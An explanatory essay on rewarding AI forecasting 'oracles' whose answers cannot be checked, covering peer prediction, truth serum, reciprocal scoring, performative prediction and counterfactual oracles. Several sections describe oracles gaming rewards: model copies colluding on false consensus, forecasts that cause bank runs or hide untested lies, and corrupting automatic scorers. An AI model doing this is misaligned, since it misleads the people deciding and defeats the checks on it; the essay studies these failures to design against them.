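Nobody will ever find out whether the money for the flood wall would have done more good elsewhere, so a developer can't score answers to that question against an outcome. But the developer can ask several oracles the question and reward each one based on how its answer relates to the others. Economists designed most of these methods for people such as survey respondents and reviewers.

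### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest rule rewards two oracles when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this rule in a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture. Lehmann explains why the rule does not reveal everything a player knows. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but expects their partner to see only a lynx, does best by writing "lynx".

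Suppose there is a 20% chance that the money would do more good elsewhere. Each oracle studies the case separately and reaches a finding. If the money really would do more good elsewhere, an oracle finds "yes" 60% of the time. If not, it still finds "yes" 10% of the time. After finding "yes", an oracle should believe that "yes" is correct with probability

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

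But it should expect another oracle to find "yes" with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. A reward for agreement therefore favours answering "no", even though the oracle thinks "yes" is more likely to be true.

The oracles can also skip the work by always saying "no". If they all do this, their answers match every time, whereas honest answers would match 76% of the time in this example.

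### Scoring an answer as a forecast of another answer

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which removes the reason to hide a rare finding. The developer treats each answer as a forecast of what a peer will say. An oracle that found "yes" expects a peer to say "yes" with a probability of 40%, and one that found "no" expects this with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. The scoring has three steps:

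- The oracle answers "yes" or "no".
- The developer converts "yes" into a forecast of 40% that a randomly chosen peer will say "yes", and "no" into a forecast of 15%.
- The developer gives this forecast a Brier score, using the peer's actual answer as the outcome.

If its peers are honest, an oracle that found "yes" has an expected penalty of 0.24 for answering "yes" and 0.30 for answering "no". An oracle that found "no" has an expected penalty of 0.13 for answering "no" and 0.19 for answering "yes". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no oracle can gain by lying if all the others are honest.

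The method assumes that all the oracles start from the same probabilities and that the developer knows them. Suppose the developer wrongly converts "yes" into a 60% forecast that another oracle will answer "yes", and "no" into a 30% forecast. An oracle that found "yes" actually expects a 40% chance, which is closer to 30%, so it would expect a higher reward for answering "no".

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If every oracle always says "no", each has a penalty of 0.02, while honest oracles have an average penalty of 0.15. Peer prediction makes it safe for an oracle to be honest when its peers are, but it can still reward a group more for agreeing on an uninformative answer.

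### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the developer to know the starting probabilities. Each oracle gives its answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. It earns one score for the accuracy of its prediction and another for its answer, which is

ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. The score is positive for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

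Suppose a large group of oracles answers the council's question and the money really would do more good elsewhere. About 60% say "yes". Those who found "yes" predicted 40% and those who found "no" predicted 15%, so the average prediction is 27%. Each "yes" earns ln(0.60/0.27) = 0.80. If the money would not do more good elsewhere, only 10% say "yes", the average prediction is 17%, and each "yes" earns −0.50. An oracle doesn't know which case it is in, so it weighs the two by its own beliefs:

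| The oracle's finding | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.28 | −0.29 |
| No | −0.37 | +0.03 |

An honest answer scores higher in both rows. An oracle's finding is evidence that others found the same thing, and those who found the opposite will underestimate how common that finding is.

The oracles must still share the same starting beliefs, and two oracles with the same finding must draw the same conclusions from it. Lehmann notes that people in published data sets often start from very different beliefs. The original method also needs a large group and a fixed list of possible answers, although later versions work with two or three respondents. Like peer prediction, it has dishonest equilibria in which the rewards are at least as high as they are for honesty.

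Most experiments on the truth serum are of little use for judging it as a training signal, because the researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their reward and so tested whether people believed this. Training by reward is more like letting people learn from their scores, and Lehmann describes two experiments that did so. In one, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Participants were not told that honesty would be rewarded, but they saw their truth-serum score after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on.

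In the other experiment, Gao and colleagues had people play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly, with the possible payments on display. The players soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed payment. The game had only four possible results per round, which made it easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the fixed payment. But a training run also has many rounds in which oracles could learn to coordinate.

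### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a simpler method. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. This target differs from an ordinary crowd median because the people who produce it are also trying to predict the other group's median.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium. If one forecaster always does the serious modelling and the other two know that somebody will, 500 million is the only equilibrium. The method therefore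 depends on forecasters trusting each other to make an effort.

It can also lead people to leave out what they alone know. Someone who has read an article in a rare language has reason to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

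They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes at random. The table shows each group's median error (lower is better), measured from the control group's mean in units of the control group's standard deviation.

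| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error over the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (Brier score) | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No incentive for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both incentives clearly improved accuracy. The small difference between them on best guesses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). When each person's 5th and 95th percentiles were also included, scoring on outcomes was better (p = 0.03).

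The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the circular part of the method, because the superforecasters did not have to predict the participants and their own prizes depended on the outcomes. Lehmann points out that participants may have considered the panel a much better guide to the truth than their own beliefs, which would make honest effort the obvious strategy. Two groups of equal skill might behave differently if each had to predict the other.

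A second study did use two such groups. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check these estimates directly, but the teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts resolved. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when nearly 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September. The ranking may still be right, but the agreement between the teams is weak evidence for it. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

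*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, suggests using the method for long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score objectively. The controlled experiment covered less than four weeks.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters build on each other's answers. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it is r, a forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

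r · ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

A forecaster earns a payment for moving the market towards the last forecast and loses one for moving it away. In the council's example, an oracle that finds "yes" moves the market from 20% to 60%. It earns 0.56 if the last forecast is 70% and loses 0.51 if it is 10%. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

The last forecaster is a good stand-in for the truth because it has seen everything the others reported. As in recursive forecasting, the average of what an honest later forecaster will say equals the earlier forecaster's honest probability. But a forecaster here can also mislead later ones.

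Suppose the first oracle finds "no". If it reports this honestly, it moves the market from 20% to 10% and earns an expected reward of 0.04. If it claims to have found "yes" and the last forecaster simply believes it, the market ends at 60% and the oracle earns 0.38. Lying earns more because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two cautious ones. If the last forecaster also has one other oracle's finding, the first oracle still earns 0.16 by lying. If the last forecaster has two others' findings, the first oracle loses 0.01 by lying, so it does better by being honest.

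So the market must keep enough independent information between each forecaster and the final one. The flat fee does this by ensuring that nobody's payment depends on a forecast made shortly after their own. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a general formula for the number of forecasters needed. The formula gives 23 in this example, far more than two, because it covers the worst case.

If everyone repeats the current forecast, nobody improves on it, so nobody earns anything. Forecasters therefore have less reason to coordinate on an uninformative answer than they do under peer prediction. But they must start with the same beliefs, and their findings must be independent given the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiments.

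### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turned peer prediction into a training signal for language models. Two models, a source and a target, answer the same question separately. A third model, which can be much smaller, scores the source. It estimates how probable the target's exact answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it. The source's reward is

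log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target)

In the council's example, a "yes" from the source raises the probability that the target says "yes" from 20% to 40%. If the target does say "yes", the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. On average, an oracle that found "yes" earns 0.10 by saying so and loses 0.08 by saying "no". If all the oracles always say "no" and the scorer has learned this, the source's answer doesn't change the scorer's prediction, so the reward is zero.

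The method also works on free text. The scorer reads a few earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question, and assigns a probability to the target's actual words. Each model serves as both source and target, and its score is its average reward as a source.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all the models share the same starting beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. "Honesty" here means giving the answer the model itself arrived at, which may be false. If all the models reversed their answers, they would earn the same reward.

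A second theorem allows different starting beliefs if the pool of models is large and diverse, but it can require many models. Suppose that two models' probabilities for an answer differ by at most a factor of two, and that seeing one answer can at most double or halve the probability of another. To guarantee with 95% confidence that lying on a yes-or-no question gains no more than 0.1, the formula requires nearly 900 participants and as many scorers, far more than the experiments used.

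In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then tried to reverse this without using any correct answers. Four copies of the ordinary Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. A scorer with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size, ranked the answers. The researchers then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

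The training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than the same training with another model judging the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. But it had little effect on ordinary Llama models that nobody had made deceptive. The reward got the model to use knowledge it already had, and the experiment gives no evidence that it can make an honest model more accurate.

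### When a weak scorer beats a stronger one

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the scorer. The same trend appeared with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which had learned to mislead people without being told to.

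Their explanation is that a strong scorer can work out the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak scorer has to rely on the source, so a good answer helps it a lot and a misleading one hurts it a lot.

The advantage disappears when the scorer is not weak. In another test, the participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the correlation between the answers' scores and their correctness.

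| Size of the scoring model (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best judge did better than the best peer-prediction scorer, and with a large scorer peer prediction favoured wrong answers. Correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for good scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several scorers on questions with known answers and choosing the best. This is sensible, but the scorer that does best on those questions may not do best on questions that never resolve.

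How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Averaged over each domain, scores and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A question about what would have done more good seems closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

These questions all came from tests with known answers, so none were forecasts. There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model trained by peer prediction made forecasts that later resolved. The tests on resolved forecasts used people. Besides the reciprocal scoring studies, Lehmann describes one in which participants predicted American football results after being told that honesty would be rewarded. Even those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts. In another study, which was meant to inform long-term forecasting,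 participants had larger average errors than random guessing would produce.

### Copies share errors and can coordinate

The most doubtful assumption about the council's oracles is that their findings are independent. Two copies of one model have read the same texts and tend to make the same mistakes, and the reward of Qiu and colleagues is higher for shared mistakes than for honest answers based on independent findings. In the council's example, honest oracles with separate findings earn an average of 0.03. If the oracles were instead copies that always gave the same answer, and that answer was "yes" 20% of the time, the average reward would be 0.50, because each answer would fully determine the other. The reward would be just as high if the shared answer had nothing to do with the truth.

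Shared errors also undermine Karger and colleagues' remedy for private information. The chance that nobody finds the article is 0.5% with 50 independent readers, but 90% with 50 copies that search identically.

People who want to collude usually have to communicate or learn each other's habits, so organisers can hinder them by keeping them anonymous and matching them at random. Copies of an AI can coordinate without communicating, since each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. For example, they could all base their answers on some obscure feature of the question's wording. If the scorer detected the feature, it could predict the target's answer without the source, and the reward would be zero. A weak scorer might miss it, so using a weak scorer to guard against deception could let this kind of coordination earn a reward.

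The theorems don't prevent this, because they show only that one oracle can't gain by deviating alone. If the source and the target are the same model, every training step changes both, so neither ever deviates alone. Even a self-resolving market has this problem. Suppose the market starts at 20%, the first copy reports 99% and all the others repeat it. The first copy earns 1.54 and the others earn nothing. Honest forecasters could expect to earn at most 0.50 in total, however much they learned. If the copies maximize their total reward, they will therefore favor the false consensus, which earns about three times as much as honest forecasting.

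Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion, but they report some early results in an appendix. In these tests, one, two or three of the four Llama participants gave deceptive answers. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, two deceivers still scored worse than the honest models, and the results for three were mixed. Even then, a participant generally scored higher with an honest answer than with a deceptive one, given what the others had said.

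These results are somewhat reassuring if the council's oracles are much larger than the scorer. But the deceivers were all told only to give convincing false answers, and they had no way to agree on which one to give. The training experiment did not test coordination either. The researchers collected and scored all the answers before training began, so the model could not learn to match peers that were changing along with it.

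Using models from different families reduces shared errors. Qiu and colleagues tried this with honest and deceptive versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and small scorers still did better than large ones. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. If most of that text describes flood walls as worth their cost, the models may give the same answer for reasons unrelated to the council's wall. A developer could also include a few oracles that have a record of answering resolved questions accurately. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly propose putting trusted forecasters at the end of the market.

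As with rewards for coherence, a developer can use questions with known answers to check whether accuracy falls while the reward rises. For this test to detect coordination, the developer would have to retrain all the participants over many rounds.

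## Scoring forecasts that change what they predict

The signals described so far work best when the forecast doesn't affect the river, but the council may raise the wall because of the forecast. A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives examples in both directions. A platform's recommendations can be self-fulfilling because people watch what it shows them, while a traffic forecast can be self-negating because drivers avoid a road that is predicted to be congested.

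Let q be the published forecast and f(q) the probability of the event once people have read the forecast. The forecast is true after publication only if f(q) = q, meaning that q is a fixed point of f.

### A flood forecast that cannot come true

Suppose the river has a 40% chance of overtopping the present wall before 2046, and a 5% chance of overtopping a higher one. The council will build the higher wall if the forecast is 30% or more. There is then no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct after the council responds to it. If the oracle publishes 40%, the council builds the higher wall and the chance falls to 5%. If it publishes 5%, the council keeps the present wall and the chance is 40%.

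There is still a best forecast under the Brier score. The expected penalty has the same form as before, (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)), but both terms now depend on the forecast.

| Published forecast | Real chance afterwards | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.363 |
| 29% | 40% | 0.252 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.110 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.170 |

The penalty is lowest at 30%, the smallest forecast that gets the wall built. This is neither the chance with the higher wall nor the chance without it, so the council can't rely on it to judge either option. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the wall was worth its cost.

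There is no fixed point because of the sudden jump at 30%. If the council's probability of building rose steadily from zero at a forecast of 20% to one at a forecast of 40%, a forecast of about 27% would be accurate. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems, which require f to be continuous, to show that accurate forecasts can exist anyway.

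Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, tells this history and drops the continuity requirement by letting the forecaster randomise. In the flood case, the oracle could publish 29.9% five times out of seven and 30% the other two. Across many such cities, about 30% would flood, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who treated 29.9% and 30% as the same number. But five cities in seven would keep a wall with a 40% chance of failing. Perdomo warns that such forecasts can be undesirable, and proves that they can pass every calibration test he considers while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

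### Retraining on the results

A developer who ignored how forecasts change outcomes would retrain the oracle on recent results. Suppose the first version tells many similar cities that they have a 40% chance of flooding. They build flood defenses, and 5% flood. The second version learns to answer 5%, so the cities stop building defenses and 40% flood. The third version answers 40% again.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a similar example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and give a general theory of when repeated retraining converges. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produced would leave it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss, counting each model's effect on the world. For a single probability under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are the fixed points, and the optimal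 forecast is usually different, like the 30% above.

By the convergence theorem, retraining under the Brier score converges if any change in the forecast changes the real chance by a smaller amount. When the council's response rises steadily between 20% and 40%, each extra point in the forecast lowers the real chance by 1.75 points, so retraining moves away from the fixed point at 27% and ends up alternating between 40% and 5%. If the response instead rose steadily between 10% and 60%, each extra point would lower the real chance by 0.7 points and retraining would converge.

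Smaller steps can also help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. If each new version moved only halfway from the old forecast to the observed frequency, the forecasts in the steep case would settle at 27%. None of this helps if the council has a sharp threshold, because the forecasts then have no value to converge to.

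### When more than one forecast would come true

Some events have several fixed points, and a proper score then favors the ones that make the outcome more predictable. Suppose a bank's customers read the oracle's forecasts. If the oracle publishes a 50% chance of a run, enough customers withdraw their money to make the chance 50%. If it publishes 95%, nearly all of them rush to withdraw, and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.0475, so the oracle scores better by publishing 95% and making a run more likely. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with expected penalties of 0.69 and 0.20.

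*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the paper's formula for the customers' behaviour, the oracle minimises its expected Brier penalty by reporting that a run is certain, even though that report is not a fixed point. The real chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054. The 10% and 90% fixed points both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so an oracle that had to report a fixed point would be indifferent between a calm bank and a probable run.

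### How far the best report is from the truth

For the Brier score, we can calculate the error exactly when f is smooth. The expected penalty simplifies to q² + f(q)(1 − 2q). At the best report its slope is zero (unless the best report is 0% or 100%), which gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) · (q − ½)

Here f′(q) is the forecast's influence, or how many points the real chance moves for each point the forecast moves. The error is zero only if f′(q) is zero or the oracle reports exactly 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any smooth, strictly proper score and a randomly chosen smooth f, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

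Even when a forecast has only a modest influence on the event, misreporting can earn a better score than honesty. Suppose the honest forecast for a flood is 17%, but gloomy forecasts drive away the businesses whose taxes maintain the wall, so each point in the forecast moves the real chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. A forecast of 17% would be accurate, but the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 6%, which lowers the real chance only to 14.8%. This example uses the drift model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022). In that model the best-scoring report always exaggerates, falling below the truth for unlikely events and above it for likely ones. Chan also considers audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting. Under a strictly proper score, no fine makes complete honesty the best policy, although large fines bring the report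 close to the truth. A flat payment combined with audits does work, but the auditor would already need to know the true probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, where the forecast influenced the outcome probabilities through a random linear function. Over 948 runs, the highest-scoring report differed from the real probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. These were toy worlds, so the result is evidence only that sizeable errors can occur outside specially constructed examples.

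For yes-or-no questions, a special score can make the error as small as the developer likes if the influence has a known limit, but it penalizes errors much more heavily in some parts of the probability scale than in others. If the influence could be as high as 0.5 and the developer wanted errors below one percentage point, an exponential score would have to penalize mistakes near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as mistakes near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every score with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. No proper score can give the guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the special score still gives some fixed points higher expected scores than others, so it would not stop an oracle from choosing the bank run.

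### Whether training would produce such reports

All these results concern the report that earns the best score, but training may not find it. Suppose the model writes eight forecasts for one city and the council reads only one of them. All eight receive a score against the same outcome, and training moves the model towards whatever happened, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods of this kind, which hold the outcome's probability fixed while they adjust the forecast, reach fixed points under suitable conditions. Which fixed point they reach depends on where the model started, so nothing systematically favours the run.

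If the developer instead sends each of the eight forecasts to a different city and compares the scores, the forecasts that made their cities more predictable will score highest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways the problem could arise. A model might search for the answer with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models with the best records, whatever produced those records. Or a model trained only on past events might begin to use its influence once it knows people are reading its forecasts.

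### Scoring only the avoidable error

The problem in the bank run comes from the second part of the Brier penalty, f(q)(1 − f(q)), which the oracle can reduce by making the outcome more certain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes subtracting an estimate of this part, so that the oracle is scored only on (q − f(q))².

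A single outcome can't provide the estimate. The developer needs at least two outcomes from cases that received the same forecast and responded to it in the same way. With n such cases, of which a share p̂ had the event, the penalty is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

If 20 similar cities received a forecast of 30% and one of them flooded, the formula gives 0.0625 − 0.0025 = 0.06. On average, the formula equals the avoidable error, whatever the number of cases. Both bank forecasts would then have an expected penalty of zero, so the oracle would gain nothing by causing or preventing a run.

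The method works as intended only if some forecast would still be true after it is published. In the flood case, the avoidable error is 0.0625 for a forecast of 30% and about 0.01 for a forecast just below 30%. The oracle would therefore publish 29.9%, and the city would not build.

Boeken and colleagues also show that forecasting each response separately can make a true forecast possible, for example 40% if the wall stays as it is and 5% if the city raises it. Both numbers are true no matter what the oracle publishes. They prove that, if the developer knows only which things influence which, a true forecast is guaranteed only when the stated conditions cover every route from the forecast to the outcome. Conditioning on the wall alone would not be enough if the forecast also changed how many houses people built upstream. However, only one response will happen, which gives the oracle a new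 way to cheat.

### Making two oracles compete

Suppose the council would accept a 40% risk of flooding to save the cost of a wall, but not a 60% risk. An honest oracle reports a 40% risk without the wall and 5% with it, so the council doesn't build the wall, and the oracle's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the oracle instead reports 60% without the wall, the council builds it. The false forecast is then never tested, and the oracle's expected penalty on the 5% forecast is only 0.0475.

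Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more oracles and reward each for being more accurate than its rivals. With two, the reward is

reward = rival's penalty − own penalty

The two oracles' rewards always add up to zero. Leading the council to a more predictable option lowers both penalties equally, so neither oracle gains from it. The council also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, such as using the more favourable one for each option. If one oracle reports 60% without the wall and the other reports 40%, the council goes by the 40% and doesn't build. The oracle that exaggerated then has an expected penalty of 0.28, compared with its rival's 0.24, so its expected reward is −0.04.

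Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the council chooses the option it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and every oracle forecasts that option honestly. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this, so an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. For the options the council rejects, the oracles merely have no reason to lie.

The proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. Real oracles would have different evidence, and Hudson leaves that case to future work. The options also have to be specific. If the council lists only "raise the wall" and "leave it", a forecast could still affect how high it builds the wall. If the list is long, the council can narrow it down by repeatedly halving it.

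Hudson tested the scheme in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding the models during training for influencing the decision. Ordinary training made the models accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both overall accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and worked faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly than when they were identical.

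As with peer prediction, using copies of one model could undermine the proof, because two oracles that always give the same answer both earn zero, whether or not it is honest. Hudson's training avoids this by holding the rival's forecast fixed during each update, so that the model learns to beat it. A model that reasoned about its copy's next answer would not treat the rival's forecast as fixed.

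### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke takes a different approach, in which the answer can't earn anything through its influence on readers. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

- The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw then decides whether to erase it.
- Usually there is no erasure. The system ends the episode with no reward, and only afterwards does the council read the answer.
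- Occasionally there is an erasure. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and computes the reward with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is I_E · S, where S is the score and I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle earns the most by reporting the probability of a flood given that nobody reads the answer. This probability doesn't depend on the answer, so there is always exactly one true forecast. It is 40% here, assuming that the council would not build without advice. When the council reads this forecast and builds, the chance of a flood falls to 5%.

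The forecast therefore describes a world in which nobody received it, and it can be far from what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if investors saw it. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 when investors saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but never on published ones.

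A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the answer is often useful as a warning, since the council needs to know how bad things will be if it does nothing. But the council might act even without the answer. Suppose it would hire its own engineers and have a 50% chance of building anyway. The honest counterfactual forecast is then 22.5%, halfway between the 40% risk if it doesn't build and the 5% risk if it does. If the council reads 22.5% and decides that the present wall is safe enough, it faces a 40% risk. The developer can reduce this danger by asking how likely a flood is if the present wall is left as it is, but the case where the answer is erased can then provide a score only if the city actually leaves the wall as it is.

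For a similar reason, the council must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expected the council to do so, it would forecast a world in which the council had read the second oracle's warning and built the wall. Its best answer would be 5%, which would be dangerously reassuring the many times the council did read it.

### What erasures cost

If the system erases 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide 100 labels. Telling a forecast of 30% from one of 40% takes about 340 outcomes, which would require about 34,000 questions. Each erased answer must also stay hidden until its question resolves, which takes about nineteen years for the flood question, so the method doesn't shorten the wait. The developer could score an erased forecast against the oracle's later forecasts, but those would have to stay hidden too.

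More frequent erasure gives more labels but leaves more people without advice. Medicine has a similar trade-off. When doctors treat the patients whom a risk score marks as high-risk, fewer of those patients fall ill, and a new score fitted to the results will underestimate their risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients and fitting the next version to that group alone. Doctors would treat these patients according to standard practice. The paper's main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely.

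This seems unfair to the patients whose scores are withheld, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives often do more harm, because they make the score inaccurate for everyone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout grows only with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population 1,000 times as large would have about 100 times the harm. They also show why a fixed point may be a poor goal. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if fully treated, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A score of 30% could be a fixed point, since it leads to moderate treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. But doctors couldn't tell from that score how much the patient needed full treatment.

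A hospital can collect many cases in which the forecast was withheld within a few months. The council's oracle would need thousands of cities willing to risk receiving no answer, and its developer would have to wait until 2046 to learn from them.

### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

The design depends on the oracle caring only about the reward for the present question. An oracle that also cared about later questions could give the same manipulative answer every time, knowing that somebody would eventually read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke reply that the developer defines the reward separately for each episode and ends the episode before anyone reads the answer. Even with the reward defined this way, training could still produce a system with wider aims. The oracle might also influence the outcome through other answers or actions, even if this answer is erased.

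Erased answers can leak. An engineer might see the stored forecast while repairing the scoring system, or another city might publish the oracle's answer to nearly the same question. Even the news that the system had erased an answer could alarm people. Such accidents are hard to rule out over nineteen years. The automatic scorer is another weak point, because an oracle that can manipulate people might also find an answer that corrupts the software. People couldn't read the erased answers to check for this without defeating the purpose of erasing them.

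Rare erasures can also make training unreliable. If the software records a reward of zero for every answer that people read, 99% of its data contains no information about accuracy and may outweigh the rest. The simple solution is to skip those answers in training. A developer could also train the oracle on resolved questions first and use erasures mainly to keep it up to date. Unlike old questions, erased questions are drawn at random from those people are asking now, so they are a fair sample. The draw comes after the answer, so the oracle can't tell which questions will count.

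The design removes the training reward for manipulating readers, but the oracle could still give a harmful answer by chance, and the council would read it.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the idea doesn't require a reward. A sequence predictor, such as a basic language model, receives a history of observations and predicts the next one. The developer adds a marker to the history each time the system erases a prediction. To get a counterfactual forecast, the developer adds the marker to the current history and asks what comes next. The predictor answers as if nobody will read its prediction.

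Armstrong points out that the developer can also ask for a prediction without the marker and compare the two. If the predictor gives a bank run a 3% chance with the marker and 95% without it, the forecast itself would probably cause the run. The comparison depends on how well the predictor understands the marker, which it has to learn from past erasures. Until 2046, the erased forecasts it learns from will include no nineteen-year forecast in which the river stayed behind the wall.

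## Scoring advice when only the chosen option is tried

Advice about a decision contains a forecast for each option, such as the chance of a flood if the city raises the wall and the chance if it doesn't. The city will do only one of these, so only one of the forecasts can resolve. One way to encourage honest forecasts is to make two oracles compete. With a single oracle, the city can sometimes choose at random, or the developer can reward the oracle when the decision turns out well.

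### How a false forecast escapes testing

Suppose the council wants to persuade farmers upstream to let their fields flood during storms, which would take pressure off the wall, and it will soon know whether they agree. There is a 60% chance that enough farmers will agree if it offers yearly payments (option A), and a 5% chance if it only appeals to their public spirit (option B). The oracle knows both figures, the council takes the option with the higher forecast, and the developer gives that forecast a Brier score.

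If the oracle is honest, the council offers payments and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.24. As in the earlier example of the wall, the oracle can lower its expected penalty with a lie that nobody will test. If it reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the council makes the appeal, which will almost certainly fail, and the oracle's expected penalty falls to 0.0475.

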